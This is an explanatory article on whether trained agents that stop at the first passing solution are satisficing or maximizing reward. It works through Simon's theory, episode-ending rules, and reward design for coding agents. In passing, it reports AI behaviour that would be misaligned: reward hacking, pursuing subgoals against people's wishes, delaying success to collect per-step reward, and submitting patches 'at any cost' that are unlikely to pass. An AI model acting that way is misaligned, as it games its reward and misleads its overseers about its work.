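# Does stopping at the first acceptable solution show that a trained agent is satisficing? The effect of ending an episode at success

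## What is satisficing, and why might stopping early seem to show it?

Satisficing means considering options one after another and taking the first that is good enough, without checking whether a better one exists. It is usually contrasted with maximizing, which means choosing whatever scores highest on some measure. Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms make decisions. Researchers now also apply the word to AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions to finish a task. Halting after finding an acceptable solution makes an agent look like a satisficer, but isn't enough to show that it is one.

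### Simon's satisficer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that the economic theory of the day required people to have a definite pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those pay-offs, and knowledge of which outcome each choice would bring, or at least of the probabilities. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices could do this. One simplification he proposed was to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, the quality at which an option counts as good enough.

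Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable, and any sensible seller would prefer $25,000, but the seller may never face the two together. Offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon also used the example of chess, where a player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Stopping at a good enough move can reduce the search enormously. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and that a search for a clearly winning line examined fewer than 100.

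In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described satisficing as the behavior of a decision maker who has to search for alternatives, has an aspiration for how good an alternative to expect, and stops searching after finding one that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

A satisficer searches until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level and then stops, even if further search would be worthwhile. An agent that stops because further search would gain it nothing may just as well be a maximizer. An observer can tell the two apart only in a case where further search would have been worthwhile.

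Simon's house-sale example shows that a maximizer can easily act like a satisficer. In an appendix, he worked out the acceptance price for a seller who knows the distribution of future offers and maximizes the expected sale price. The best acceptance price today equals the expected price from refusing today and choosing optimally afterwards, so the seller can compute it backward from the last day. Suppose that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that a refused offer cannot be accepted later, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the final day. The expected price is 0.5 with one day left, 0.625 with two and about 0.695 with three. A maximizing seller with three days left after today should therefore accept anything above 0.695. Someone who saw this seller refuse 0.6 yesterday and accept 0.72 today could not rule out that the seller was a satisficer with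 an aspiration level of 0.7.

Economists had the same problem on a larger scale when they cited the downward slope of demand curves as evidence that consumers maximize. In his lecture, Simon responded with the economist Gary Becker's result that many decision rules, including quite irrational ones, produce downward slopes, because a change in prices changes what buyers can afford. The slope came largely from buyers' circumstances, so it was weak evidence of how they chose. Simon also accepted that satisficing with adaptive aspirations might match optimal choice in the long run, once the costs of search are included.

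Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, identify two research traditions that have since developed. The first treats satisficing as a variant of optimization for problems with known risks, usually an inferior one. The second studies it as a practical strategy under real uncertainty, where it can work very well. Machine-learning versions mostly resemble the first. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, studied an agent that repeatedly picks among options with unknown average rewards. They scored each pick 1 if the option's average reward met a threshold and 0 otherwise, and proved that the resulting problems are equivalent to standard problems with maximizing objectives. So "satisficing" can describe an agent's goal of meeting a threshold even when the agent pursues that goal by maximizing. Such an agent need not stop early,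 and if it must be certain that its option meets the threshold, it never stops exploring.

In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner extended the idea to more general learning problems, in which actions also change the situation the agent faces next. They note that reinforcement learning research typically looks for an optimal way of acting. Their learner instead accepts any way of acting whose average reward exceeds a set level. When such a way exists, the learner's expected total shortfall below that level stays bounded however long it runs. This learner was designed to satisfice, and it is harder to tell whether an agent is satisficing when nobody designed it to.

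### Why it matters for AI risk

Several arguments about dangerous AI start from maximization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that nearly any goal creates subgoals, and that a system may pursue a subgoal against people's wishes because doing so still maximizes its expected reward. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) says the AI safety field regards the unintended consequences of maximization as a major source of risk from very capable agents. Its two examples are reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. The paper proposes an agent that aims for expected results within an acceptable range and chooses among the ways of achieving them partly by how safe they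 are.

A satisficer looks less worrying than a maximizer because it has no use for more money, computing power or control once it has reached its aspiration level. If ordinary training already produced satisficers, some of the danger would disappear without anyone having to work to remove it.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a single insatiable preference is enough to keep an AI from ever being satisfied. A person needs only so much oxygen but may want to improve the world without limit, so their preferences as a whole have no limit. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint one car red could keep spending resources to become more certain that the car is red and to guard it against repainting. The argument applies well to an agent that maximizes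 a goal with a ceiling, because such an agent gains from every small increase in certainty. It applies less well to a satisficer in Simon's sense, which by definition leaves some available gains untaken. The page adds that even an AI that could be fully satisfied might need a whole solar system first, and might ruin the Earth in the process.

There is also a commercial obstacle. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that companies have little reason to build AIs that do only the minimum, because users will not want them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is more hopeful about a narrower case, an AI that seeks only a high score from a grader. Developers could easily satisfy such an AI by giving it the score, although Redwood warns that this does not scale indefinitely. Evidence of satisficing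 would therefore have some value, mostly for systems of moderate ability, but it would not settle the matter.

In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, nine debugging and code-review tasks from a real software project. With no special instructions, the agent typically read the file named in the task, picked out the most obvious problem, proposed a fix and stopped. WUJI calls this "classic satisficing behavior". When the prompt expressed trust in the agent's judgment, its investigative steps across the nine tasks rose from 23 to 42, and the number of problems it found that the task descriptions had not mentioned rose from 32 to 51. WUJI describes this change as a shift from satisficing to maximizing. Five repeat runs gave a similar though smaller difference. A threatening prompt that also told the agent to exhaust all options made no significant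 difference.

This is a small study by an independent researcher who sorted the problems by hand, and it draws no conclusion about AI risk. It shows how natural it is to call an early stop satisficing, but also a weakness in that label, since the same model, given the same code, stopped at a different point when its instructions changed. The experiment did not reward looking further in either case, so the early stop cannot show that the agent passed up anything its training had taught it to pursue.

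Where reward ends once a success condition is met, an agent that maximizes reward would stop at the first solution that passes, as a satisficer would. Observing that trained agents stop there therefore cannot show which of the two they are, though it may suggest that they are satisficers and that the dangers of limitless maximizing do not apply to them.

### Rewards, policies and endings

Developers train many AI agents with reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment or a grader returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. An episode is one run of a task in training or testing, and it ends once the agent can earn no further reward. A coding episode might begin with a bug report and end when the tests pass.

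The return is the total reward of an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. With rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to the last step T, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T.$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 1, delay costs nothing.

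A policy is the rule an agent learns in training for picking its next action. Luck also affects what happens, so we compare policies by expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. A reward maximizer is an agent whose policy yields the highest expected return available to it. This definition concerns only results, so an agent can meet it without wanting reward or even representing it internally. Training pushes an agent toward such a policy but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

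A terminal state is one from which no further reward can follow, such as when the game is won or the robot has fallen over. A time cut-off stops a run that could have continued, as when a developer halts a walking robot after 1,000 steps to save computing time. The run yields no more reward in either case, but the learning algorithm should treat the two differently. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the expected return from that state onward, and score each step as its reward plus γ times the value of the next state. That second term is zero at a terminal state but should be kept at a time cut-off.

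Mistaking a cut-off for a true ending can cause a large error. If the robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, walking forever is worth 100. An algorithm that handles the cut-off correctly values the final step at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. One that treats it as a true ending values the same step at 1, because it counts no reward after the cut-off. But a time limit that is part of the task, such as the clock in a chess tournament, is a true ending, and a good policy takes it into account.

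### A task with ten attempts

We can make the comparison exact with a toy task in which an agent gets up to ten attempts at a problem. Each attempt yields a solution whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The grader counts a solution as a success if its quality is at least 0.7, the pass mark. The ten-attempt limit is part of the task, so it is a true ending. In the basic version, the agent sees the quality of every solution, attempts carry no penalty, and earlier solutions stay available, unlike the refused offers in Simon's house sale. Each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

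Suppose that the first three attempts score 0.41, 0.55 and 0.72, that the third passes, and that the task stays open. An agent that maximizes its chance of a pass now has nothing left to gain, because that chance is already 1. It values a solution of 0.72 as much as one of 0.99. Such an agent is maximizing a binary reward, which is 1 for any pass, however good, and 0 for a failure.

An agent that maximizes quality would keep trying. The seven remaining attempts have a 90% chance of producing something better than 0.72, and using them all and keeping the best solution raises the expected quality to about 0.88. A graded reward, which keeps rising with the quality of the solution, favors this behavior.

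The satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 stops at 0.72. It may have the same information as the quality maximizer, including the 90%, but it does not pursue the improvement.

The remaining agent follows a learned routine of making an attempt, running the check, and stopping when the check passes. Perhaps training rewarded that sequence so often that it became fixed. This agent does not need to predict reward or have its own standard for the solution. It also stops at 0.72. But if the check wrongly passed the first solution, which scored 0.41, this agent would stop there, while a satisficer that could see the solution's true quality would try again.

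## Why does a reward maximizer stop at the first success when success ends the episode?

In the ten-attempt task, the quality maximizer behaved differently from the other agents only because it could continue after the third attempt passed. In a success-ended episode, the environment stops the agent as soon as it meets the success condition. All of the agents would then finish at 0.72 with the same reward, whatever they would have done with the other seven attempts.

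### Nothing counts after a terminal state

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a terminal state as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 each time. Its value V is the next reward plus the discounted value of being in the same state again, so V = 0 + γV. For any γ below 1, the only solution is V = 0. V is also 0 when γ = 1, because it is a sum of zero rewards.

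The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post about a library of training environments, gives the matching rule for learning algorithms: an action that ends the episode is worth only its immediate reward. If the third attempt passes, it is worth exactly 1, and the seven unused attempts do not affect that value.

The value after success is zero because the return counts no reward after the episode ends. A solution that scores 0.72 may have plenty of room for improvement, and its users may care about that, but the return doesn't include that potential improvement.

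With binary reward, an episode has at most one nonzero reward, given on the attempt that passes. If attempt T passes, the return is γ^(T−1), and if no attempt passes, it is 0. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this for any task that gives reward only at the end. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of success, so any agent that keeps trying until its first pass has an expected return of 0.972, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

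With a discount of 0.95 per attempt, it earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 0.3 \times (0.7 \times 0.95)^{t-1} = 0.3 \times \frac{1 - 0.665^{10}}{1 - 0.665} \approx 0.880.$$

The discount can also represent a 1 − γ chance that the interaction is interrupted before the next step. Under this interpretation, 0.880 is the probability that the agent passes before an interruption.

Discounting changes what the agent maximizes. At a discount factor of 0.95, a method that passes on the first attempt 90% of the time and otherwise never passes is worth 0.9, while one that always passes on the fourth attempt is worth 0.95³, or about 0.857. A maximizer therefore picks the first method, even though the second is more reliable. Adalat and colleagues bound this distortion. In the ten-attempt task, a discount factor of at least 0.9989 keeps the expected return within 0.01 of the success probability.

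### When the environment closes the episode

If the environment ends the episode at the first success, the agent does not decide whether to stop. Nothing it would have done afterwards can affect its return, and the proof is short.

Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened in the episode so far, and let π(a | h) be the probability that policy π takes action a after h. Let P(o | h, a) be the probability that the environment responds with o. The expected return J adds up the returns of all possible episodes e, weighting each by its probability:

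$$J(\pi) = \sum_{e} G(e) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The agent acts only while the episode is open, so no history in this product contains a pass. Suppose a second policy π′ matches π on every history without a pass and can do anything after a pass. Every factor in the product is the same for both policies, so J(π′) = J(π). If π maximizes expected return, so does π′.

So if the task stayed open after a pass, one maximizing policy would make all ten attempts and another would stop at the first pass. The satisficer from the ten-attempt task has the second kind of policy. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) also formulates satisficing as a reinforcement-learning policy. With the aspiration level at the pass mark of 0.7, the satisficer keeps trying until it passes, as a maximizer does. Its expected return is the highest available, so it is itself a reward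 maximizer in this environment. Its behavior differs from a maximizer's only in environments where success does not end the episode.

The match holds only if the satisficer's aspiration level is at least 0.7, the threshold for success. With an aspiration level of 0.6, it sometimes settles for a solution that fails. The first solution it accepts has a 75% chance of reaching 0.7, so its overall success rate is 0.75 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 0.745. With an aspiration level of 0.8, it earns the full 0.972, because the episode ends at the first solution that reaches 0.7, even one of 0.72 that it would have rejected. Training on episodes that end at success can therefore select against aspiration levels below 0.7, but not against higher ones.

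### When the agent could decline a success

Other episodes are agent-ended, which means they close when the agent submits its work or declares it finished. Suppose the agent sees the quality of each solution before deciding whether to submit it, and loses any solution it declines, as Simon's seller lost refused offers. An agent that holds out for a second pass needs two passes in ten attempts, and the chance of that is

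$$1 - 0.7^{10} - 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.851.$$

Submitting the first passing solution succeeds 97.2% of the time, so a maximizer submits it. It would make the same choice at any point in the episode. If it has a passing solution that scores 0.72 after three attempts, it gets a reward of 1 by submitting it, but has only a 91.8% chance of finding another pass in the remaining seven attempts. With one attempt left, that chance is 30%.

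This disadvantage comes entirely from the deadline. With unlimited attempts, the agent would eventually get another pass, so an undiscounted maximizer would lose nothing by declining the first. A discounted maximizer would still submit, because even if it can keep its solution, submitting one attempt later is worth only 0.95. If it also loses the solution, holding out for a second pass is worth 0.684, against 0.880 for taking the first.

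A cost per attempt has the same effect. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, study how many answers to sample from a language model when each sample costs c and the best one so far, with reward z, stays available. At each point the value of the situation is the better of stopping and continuing:

$$V(z) = \max\{\, z,\; \mathbb{E}[V(z')] - c \,\},$$

where z′ is the best reward after one more sample. Their method deals with graded scores, but binary reward makes the answer very simple. After a pass, z is 1, and no future can be worth more than 1, so continuing is worth at most 1 − c. *Re-FORC* (2025), which concerns how long a model should go on reasoning, derives the gain from continuing as p(1 − z) minus the cost, where p is the chance that the next try succeeds. In the ten-attempt task with a cost of 0.01, that gain is 0.29 before the first pass and −0.01 after it. Designers sometimes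 add such a cost on purpose: one reward rule in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) charges a model 0.5 for editing an image that is already correct.

In all these versions, the satisficer and the maximizer submit the same solution at the same moment. The maximizer submits because continuing would lower its expected return. The satisficer would submit even if continuing raised its expected return, but continuing never raises it in this task.

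### When waiting costs nothing

Now suppose that the agent keeps its solutions, attempts carry no penalty, rewards aren't discounted, and the agent can always submit before the deadline. Submitting the 0.72 solution immediately earns 1, the same as submitting it or any other passing solution later, so the maximizer is indifferent between submitting now and later.

Search theory has long allowed for such ties. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) describes a model by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which a searcher pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes. Each box has a reservation value, the value of a prize in hand that would make the expected gain from opening the box equal to its cost. The optimal searcher stops once its best prize exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box. If its best prize equals the highest of those values, it is indifferent between stopping and opening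 another box.

If an attempt carries a penalty of c and has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1, its reservation value z solves 0.3(1 − z) = c, so z = 1 − c/0.3. With a penalty of 0.03, z is 0.9, and an agent holding a pass worth 1 should stop. With no penalty, z is 1, the same as the value of the pass, so the agent is indifferent between stopping and trying again.

When stopping and continuing earn the same reward, theorists have to assume which one the agent chooses. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which is about when AI agents should stop acquiring tools for a task, assumes that the agent stops. Training may produce either behavior. So the claim that a maximizer would stop at the first success is too strong here, since it might also maximize reward by polishing its solution until the deadline.

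Discounting does not always remove the tie. In a clock-ended episode, which runs for a fixed number of steps, the environment may reward success only on the last step. Adalat and colleagues prove that discounting then multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so it cannot change which policy is best. With ten attempts and a discount factor of 0.95, every return is multiplied by 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so a pass on the third attempt is worth the same as a pass on the ninth.

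### When a maximizer postpones success

A maximizer may also avoid success even though success ends the episode. Suppose that success pays R, that each step of delay pays r, and that success stays available. Taking it now is worth R. Waiting one step and then taking it is worth r + γR. Waiting is better when

$$r + \gamma R > R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > (1 - \gamma) R.$$

With a success reward of R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent does better by delaying success if the reward for each step of delay is above a limit of 0.05. The comparison is the same at every step, so above this limit an agent with no deadline never finishes. For example, if the reward for delay is 0.06 per step, waiting forever is worth 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 from succeeding now. Waiting forever is worth only 0.8 if that reward is 0.04, so the agent takes the success. Without discounting,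 the limit is zero, so any positive reward for delay is enough to make the agent wait forever.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) uses the same arithmetic in reverse, treating a terminal state worth V as one that gives a reward of (1 − γ)V on every step forever. With γ = 0.95, a success worth 1 is like a reward of 0.05 on every step forever, and a maximizer gives that up only for something worth more.

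With a deadline, the agent delays success instead of avoiding it. If it has seven steps left and receives a reward of 0.06 per step, it does best to collect all seven rewards and succeed at the last moment, for a total of about 1.06. If declining a success means losing it, the per-step reward, r, must also make up for the risk of not succeeding later. With one attempt left, declining is worth r plus a 30% chance of a later success worth 0.95, so r would have to exceed 0.715.

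Some theoretical work rules out endless delay by definition. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) notes that there are decision problems whose optimal policies never reach the terminal state. It therefore calls a problem "episodic" only if every optimal policy reaches that state with probability 1.

Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, studied postponed success in spacecraft docking. They first prove that an agent gets a higher return by staying outside the goal when entering it gives no reward and ends the episode. With reward r per step and discount factor γ, hovering just outside gives a return of r/(1 − γ), while entering after k steps gives r(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is always less. In their simulations of a small satellite, the baseline agent entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task.

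In both the proof and the simulations, approaching the goal cut off future reward that was worth more than the goal, but for slightly different reasons. In the simulations, hovering earned 99% as much reward per step as being docked, so docking should have been slightly better. But the baseline also used a safety method that scales down all later rewards whenever the spacecraft breaks a rule, such as a speed limit near the port. They calculated that at the maximum setting for that speed limit, being docked kept only 2.3% of its value. When they added a separate signal for success, which the safety method could not scale down, the agent completed the task in 79.4% of episodes.

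Rewards learned from human or expert examples can cause the same problem by accident. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined a training method that rewards an agent for resembling an expert. In their three-state example, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but the agent can step back and repeat the first move. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns more only if the repeated move earns less than about 2% of what the finishing move earns. A fully trained reward model would give the repeated move about 63% as much as the finishing move, so the agent would earn more by circling before it finished.

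Penalties reverse the effect. Kobayashi (2023) points out in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* that if every ordinary reward is negative, a terminal value of zero makes any ending attractive, including failure. In one set of pendulum-balancing runs with the standard terminal value of zero, shifting the rewards from always positive to always negative cut the average return from about 5,500 to 36. A step penalty meant to encourage prompt stopping therefore has to be small. In the ten-attempt task, a maximizer that was free to quit would make no attempts if the penalty per attempt were above 0.3.

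### Behavior after success goes untrained

An episode that ends at success produces no examples of what to do afterwards. The Farama Foundation warns in its documentation that further steps after an episode has ended "will return undefined results". Some training software does record a step just after the episode ends, while the environment resets, but that step contains a leftover observation. In the technical blog post *The Value of Autoresetting*, pseudo-rnd-thoughts advises leaving it out of the training calculation.

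The learning algorithm strengthens or weakens only the actions that the agent took. If the agent never acts after a pass, there are no later actions to strengthen or weaken. A policy that would keep improving its solution after a pass therefore receives the same rewards for the same actions as a policy that would stop, no matter how many episodes of this type are run. As a result, training does not favor either a maximizer or a satisficer whose aspiration level equals the pass mark.

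When the agent decides when to end the episode, it does sometimes decline to submit a passing solution while exploring. It may find that it succeeds less often when it does this, which teaches it to submit the first solution that passes. But a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 already does that, so this lesson doesn't distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer either. If waiting carries no penalty, declining and submitting earn the same reward on average, so training doesn't consistently reinforce either.

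When every training episode ends at the first success, the agent never has to choose between stopping and going on after succeeding. The reward from those episodes therefore doesn't determine what it will do if a developer leaves a finished task open. The agent's neural network will still produce some action, which will depend on how its training in other situations carries over.

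## Who decides that the task is over in present-day training?

When every training episode ends at success, reward cannot distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer. But the people who build an environment choose how its episodes end. Some end the episode at the first success, and others let it run for a fixed time. People who train language models usually let the model decide when to stop, and it gets no pass or fail result until it does.

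### Robots that stop and robots that stay

In Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, an episode can end in two ways. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching a terminal state, with success as one example, and truncation as a cut-off such as a time limit. Designers can therefore make success end the episode, but the library does not require it. The Farama Foundation's reference page *Env* gives both reaching the goal and walking into lava as examples of termination, so the end of an episode does not by itself show that the agent succeeded.

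*AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer et al., 2025) uses different endings for two tasks in one suite of simulated robots. In the pushing task, the robot pushes a block, and the episode ends as soon as the block's center crosses a line. The robot loses reward at every step in proportion to the block's distance from the goal and receives a one-time bonus for finishing, so a maximizer finishes as fast as it can. In the reaching task, the robot moves the tip of its arm to a target. The episode runs for a fixed time, and the robot earns a bonus on every step that the tip is close to the target.

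The reaching task runs for a fixed time because an arm often arrives at the target with some speed left and cannot stop at once. If the episode ended on arrival, the arm would only have to touch the target briefly. Because the episode continues, the arm has to learn to stay there. A maximizer holds still at the target because every further step there earns reward, so holding still doesn't show that the agent is satisficing.

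The Farama Foundation's *Reach* task also runs for a fixed time. It never terminates, and the environment truncates each episode after 50 steps, or two seconds of simulated time. By default, the reward is −1 for each step, or 0 if the gripper is within 5 cm of the target. An arm that takes ten steps to reach the target and then stays there gets a total reward of −10. If it instead drifts away after five steps there and stays away for the remaining 35, it gets −45.

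Designers can choose different endings for similar tasks. In AnyBody, the episode ends once the block has crossed the line, but in the Farama Foundation's *Push*, the robot has to keep the block at the target indefinitely. Designers can also use different rules in training and testing. ManiSkill, another robotics suite, does this by keeping test episodes running after success.

Some agents are still trained in episodes that end at success. In *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties*, Zaim, Daniel and colleagues (2026) trained a four-wheeled robot to drive to a given position and heading. The penalty at each step grows with the robot's distance from its goal. The episode ends after 800 steps or once the robot is within 15 cm and 10 degrees of the goal, so parking 14 cm away counts as much as parking 2 cm away.

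A further test used a 10 cm limit, which required the robot to continue past the point where its training episodes had ended. In the simulator used for training, the success rate of one version fell from 96% to 78%. A stricter limit is harder for any robot, so the ending rule may not have caused the drop. The success rate of another version, trained with simpler physics, fell only from 100% to 98%. Evidently, a policy can still perform well past the point where its training episodes ended, even though the reward never required it to.

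### One response, one grade

Developers train language models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), a survey, describes this kind of training as a single-step task. The model receives a prompt and writes one response, and the episode then ends, whether the response is right or wrong. The reward is a single score for the whole response.

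Such an episode is agent-ended, because the model decides when its response is complete. It may try one method, get a result that seems doubtful, try another and compare the two before answering. All ten attempts of the toy task could happen within one response, and the grader would see only the final answer. If the third attempt is correct, the episode does not stop there, and the model gets no signal that it has succeeded.

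### Submitting a software repair

The same arrangement extends to tasks with many steps. In software repair, an agent receives a bug report, explores the code, edits files and runs commands. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open-weight language model on 7,249 such tasks. A submit command ends the episode. The environment then runs tests the agent has not seen and gives a reward of 1 if the repaired code passes and 0 otherwise.

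The agent can run the project's existing tests and write temporary scripts, but these may not cover everything the hidden tests check. Its prompt included an instruction to submit "when you are satisfied" with the changes, and advice to reproduce the error, confirm that it was gone, think about unusual cases and run the existing tests. An agent that submits as soon as its own checks pass may simply be following these instructions.

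Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty for long runs. If s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, n is the number of turns, L is the threshold at which the penalty starts, and T is the maximum number of turns, the final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} s, & n < L, \\[4pt] s - \dfrac{n - L}{T - L}, & n \ge L. \end{cases}$$

L was 10 throughout. T was 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second, so the penalty for each turn after the tenth was 1/30 (about 0.033) at first and 1/70 (about 0.014) later.

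| Turns used | Pass, first stage | Failure, first stage | Pass, second stage | Failure, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 40 | 0 | −1 | 0.57 | −0.43 |

In the first stage, passing on the last permitted turn earned no more reward than failing on the tenth. An agent facing a bug it could not fix maximized its reward by submitting something by turn 10. This would look like satisficing with very low standards, but a maximizer would do the same.

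The training algorithm can make the penalty matter more than these figures suggest. It runs the agent ten times on each task and scores each run by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose all ten runs pass in the first stage, five in 10 turns and five in 16. The rewards are 1 and 0.8, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the short runs score +1 and the long ones −1. Five passes and five failures of equal length would produce the same scores. Once the agent passes a task reliably, its rewards on that task differ only by how long it takes, so further training on the task only favors finishing sooner.

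Golubev and colleagues also point out that the reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. A patch with a 5% chance of passing earns an average reward of 0.05, while admitting failure earns nothing. So a submission doesn't always mean that the agent considers its solution acceptable.

### When another check pays

In the basic version of the ten-attempt task, the agent could see the quality of each solution and compare it with the pass mark. A software-repair agent has to estimate the chance that its work will pass. Suppose that this chance is p now and would be p′ after one more round of checking and repair, and that the round costs c. Submitting now is worth p and checking first is worth p′ − c, so a maximizer should check when

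$$p' - p > c.$$

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) uses essentially this rule, continuing only while one more round of repair would raise the expected chance of a valid solution by more than a set amount. Because the rule counts only the next round's expected gain, it can stop too early when one more round isn't worthwhile by itself but two rounds together would be.

If submitting now would pass with probability 0.8, a check that repairs half of the remaining faults would raise that probability to 0.9. With the penalty that Golubev and colleagues used, and more than ten turns already taken, the check is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than three turns in the first stage or fewer than seven in the second. A five-turn check would therefore be worthwhile only in the second stage, even though the code, the bug and the agent's confidence are the same in both.

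The gain can also be negative, because a repair may break working code. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* describes cases in which the share of solutions that pass the agent's own verification keeps rising while the share that are actually valid peaks and then falls. An agent that relied on its own checks would continue past that peak.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) discounts the agent's reward when it checks before committing. In its model task, one of several boxes holds a prize, and the agent can either commit to a box or look inside one first, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ. In the paper's analogy, looking is like writing a unit test, and committing is like going ahead with the bug fix. If the agent is already more than γ sure of a box, it should commit, because even a check that revealed where the prize was would leave it with only γ times the full reward. With γ = 0.95, for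 example, an agent that is 96% sure of a box should commit without looking.

### Agents that finish the work but don't submit it

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that made the opposite mistake. The researchers also trained software-repair agents with a submit command and a reward of 1 or 0. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs reached a limit on time, turns or text without submitting, and so received a reward of 0. When the researchers tested the code from these runs, 24.3% of the runs had resolved the issue. Nearly 5% of all runs therefore produced a working repair that went unrewarded.

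The paper attributes these failures to underconfidence. The agents kept writing and changing tests, or wrote tests so strict that their own correct repairs could not pass. They were neither satisficing well nor maximizing, since submitting those repairs would have earned the full reward.

To fix this, Song and colleagues made the environment submit whatever code existed when a run reached a limit. If that code passed, the run earned 0.5 instead of 1. They also told the agent after every turn how many turns remained.

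The size of this partial reward affects how much checking is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the agent reaches the limit before the check can improve its work, and let α be the share of the reward that a forced submission earns. Checking is better than submitting now when

$$(1 - q)\,p' + q\,\alpha\, p > p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < \frac{p' - p}{p' - \alpha p}.$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, as before, and checking has no other drawback. At half reward (α = 0.5), the check is worthwhile only if the risk of reaching the limit is below 20%. Under the original rule, which gave nothing to an unsubmitted repair, the risk would have to be below about 11%. If a forced submission earned the full reward, the check would be worthwhile at any risk short of certainty, because running out of time would carry no penalty. Half reward therefore makes a maximizer more willing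 to keep checking than the original rule did, while still giving it a reason to submit in time.

The trained agent did become more thorough. Its runs grew longer during reinforcement learning, and in testing they most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, out of a maximum of 150. Before reinforcement learning, the same model tended to submit earlier and resolved 57.8% of the test issues, compared with 61.4% afterwards. A maximizer would behave this way under a reward that doesn't penalize turns until the limit is reached. But the training may also have made the agent better at long debugging sessions, which would make extra turns more useful to it.

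Developers disagree about what to do with runs that reach a limit. The earlier DeepSWE project left them out of the learning calculation. When Song and colleagues tried that, the reward declined steadily and training eventually collapsed. They suggest that the results differed because their agent had already learned from many long examples and faced harder problems. Golubev and colleagues also advise caution, since many of their overlong runs contained repetitive loops, and an agent never learns to avoid loops if training discards the runs that contain them.

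### What developers charge for extra work

With no penalty for attempts and no discounting, a maximizer in the ten-attempt task had no reason to prefer stopping to continuing. Length penalties can create a reason to stop, though they differ in what they penalize.

*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, penalizes length only in successful runs. A successful run gets a reward of 1 if the agent writes no more than a set amount of text, N. If the agent writes a larger amount, n, the reward is 1 − α ln(n/N), where α sets the strength of the penalty, so each doubling of the text beyond N lowers the reward by about 0.69α. A failed run gets 0 regardless of length, and a run that solves the task but reaches a limit gets 0.5.

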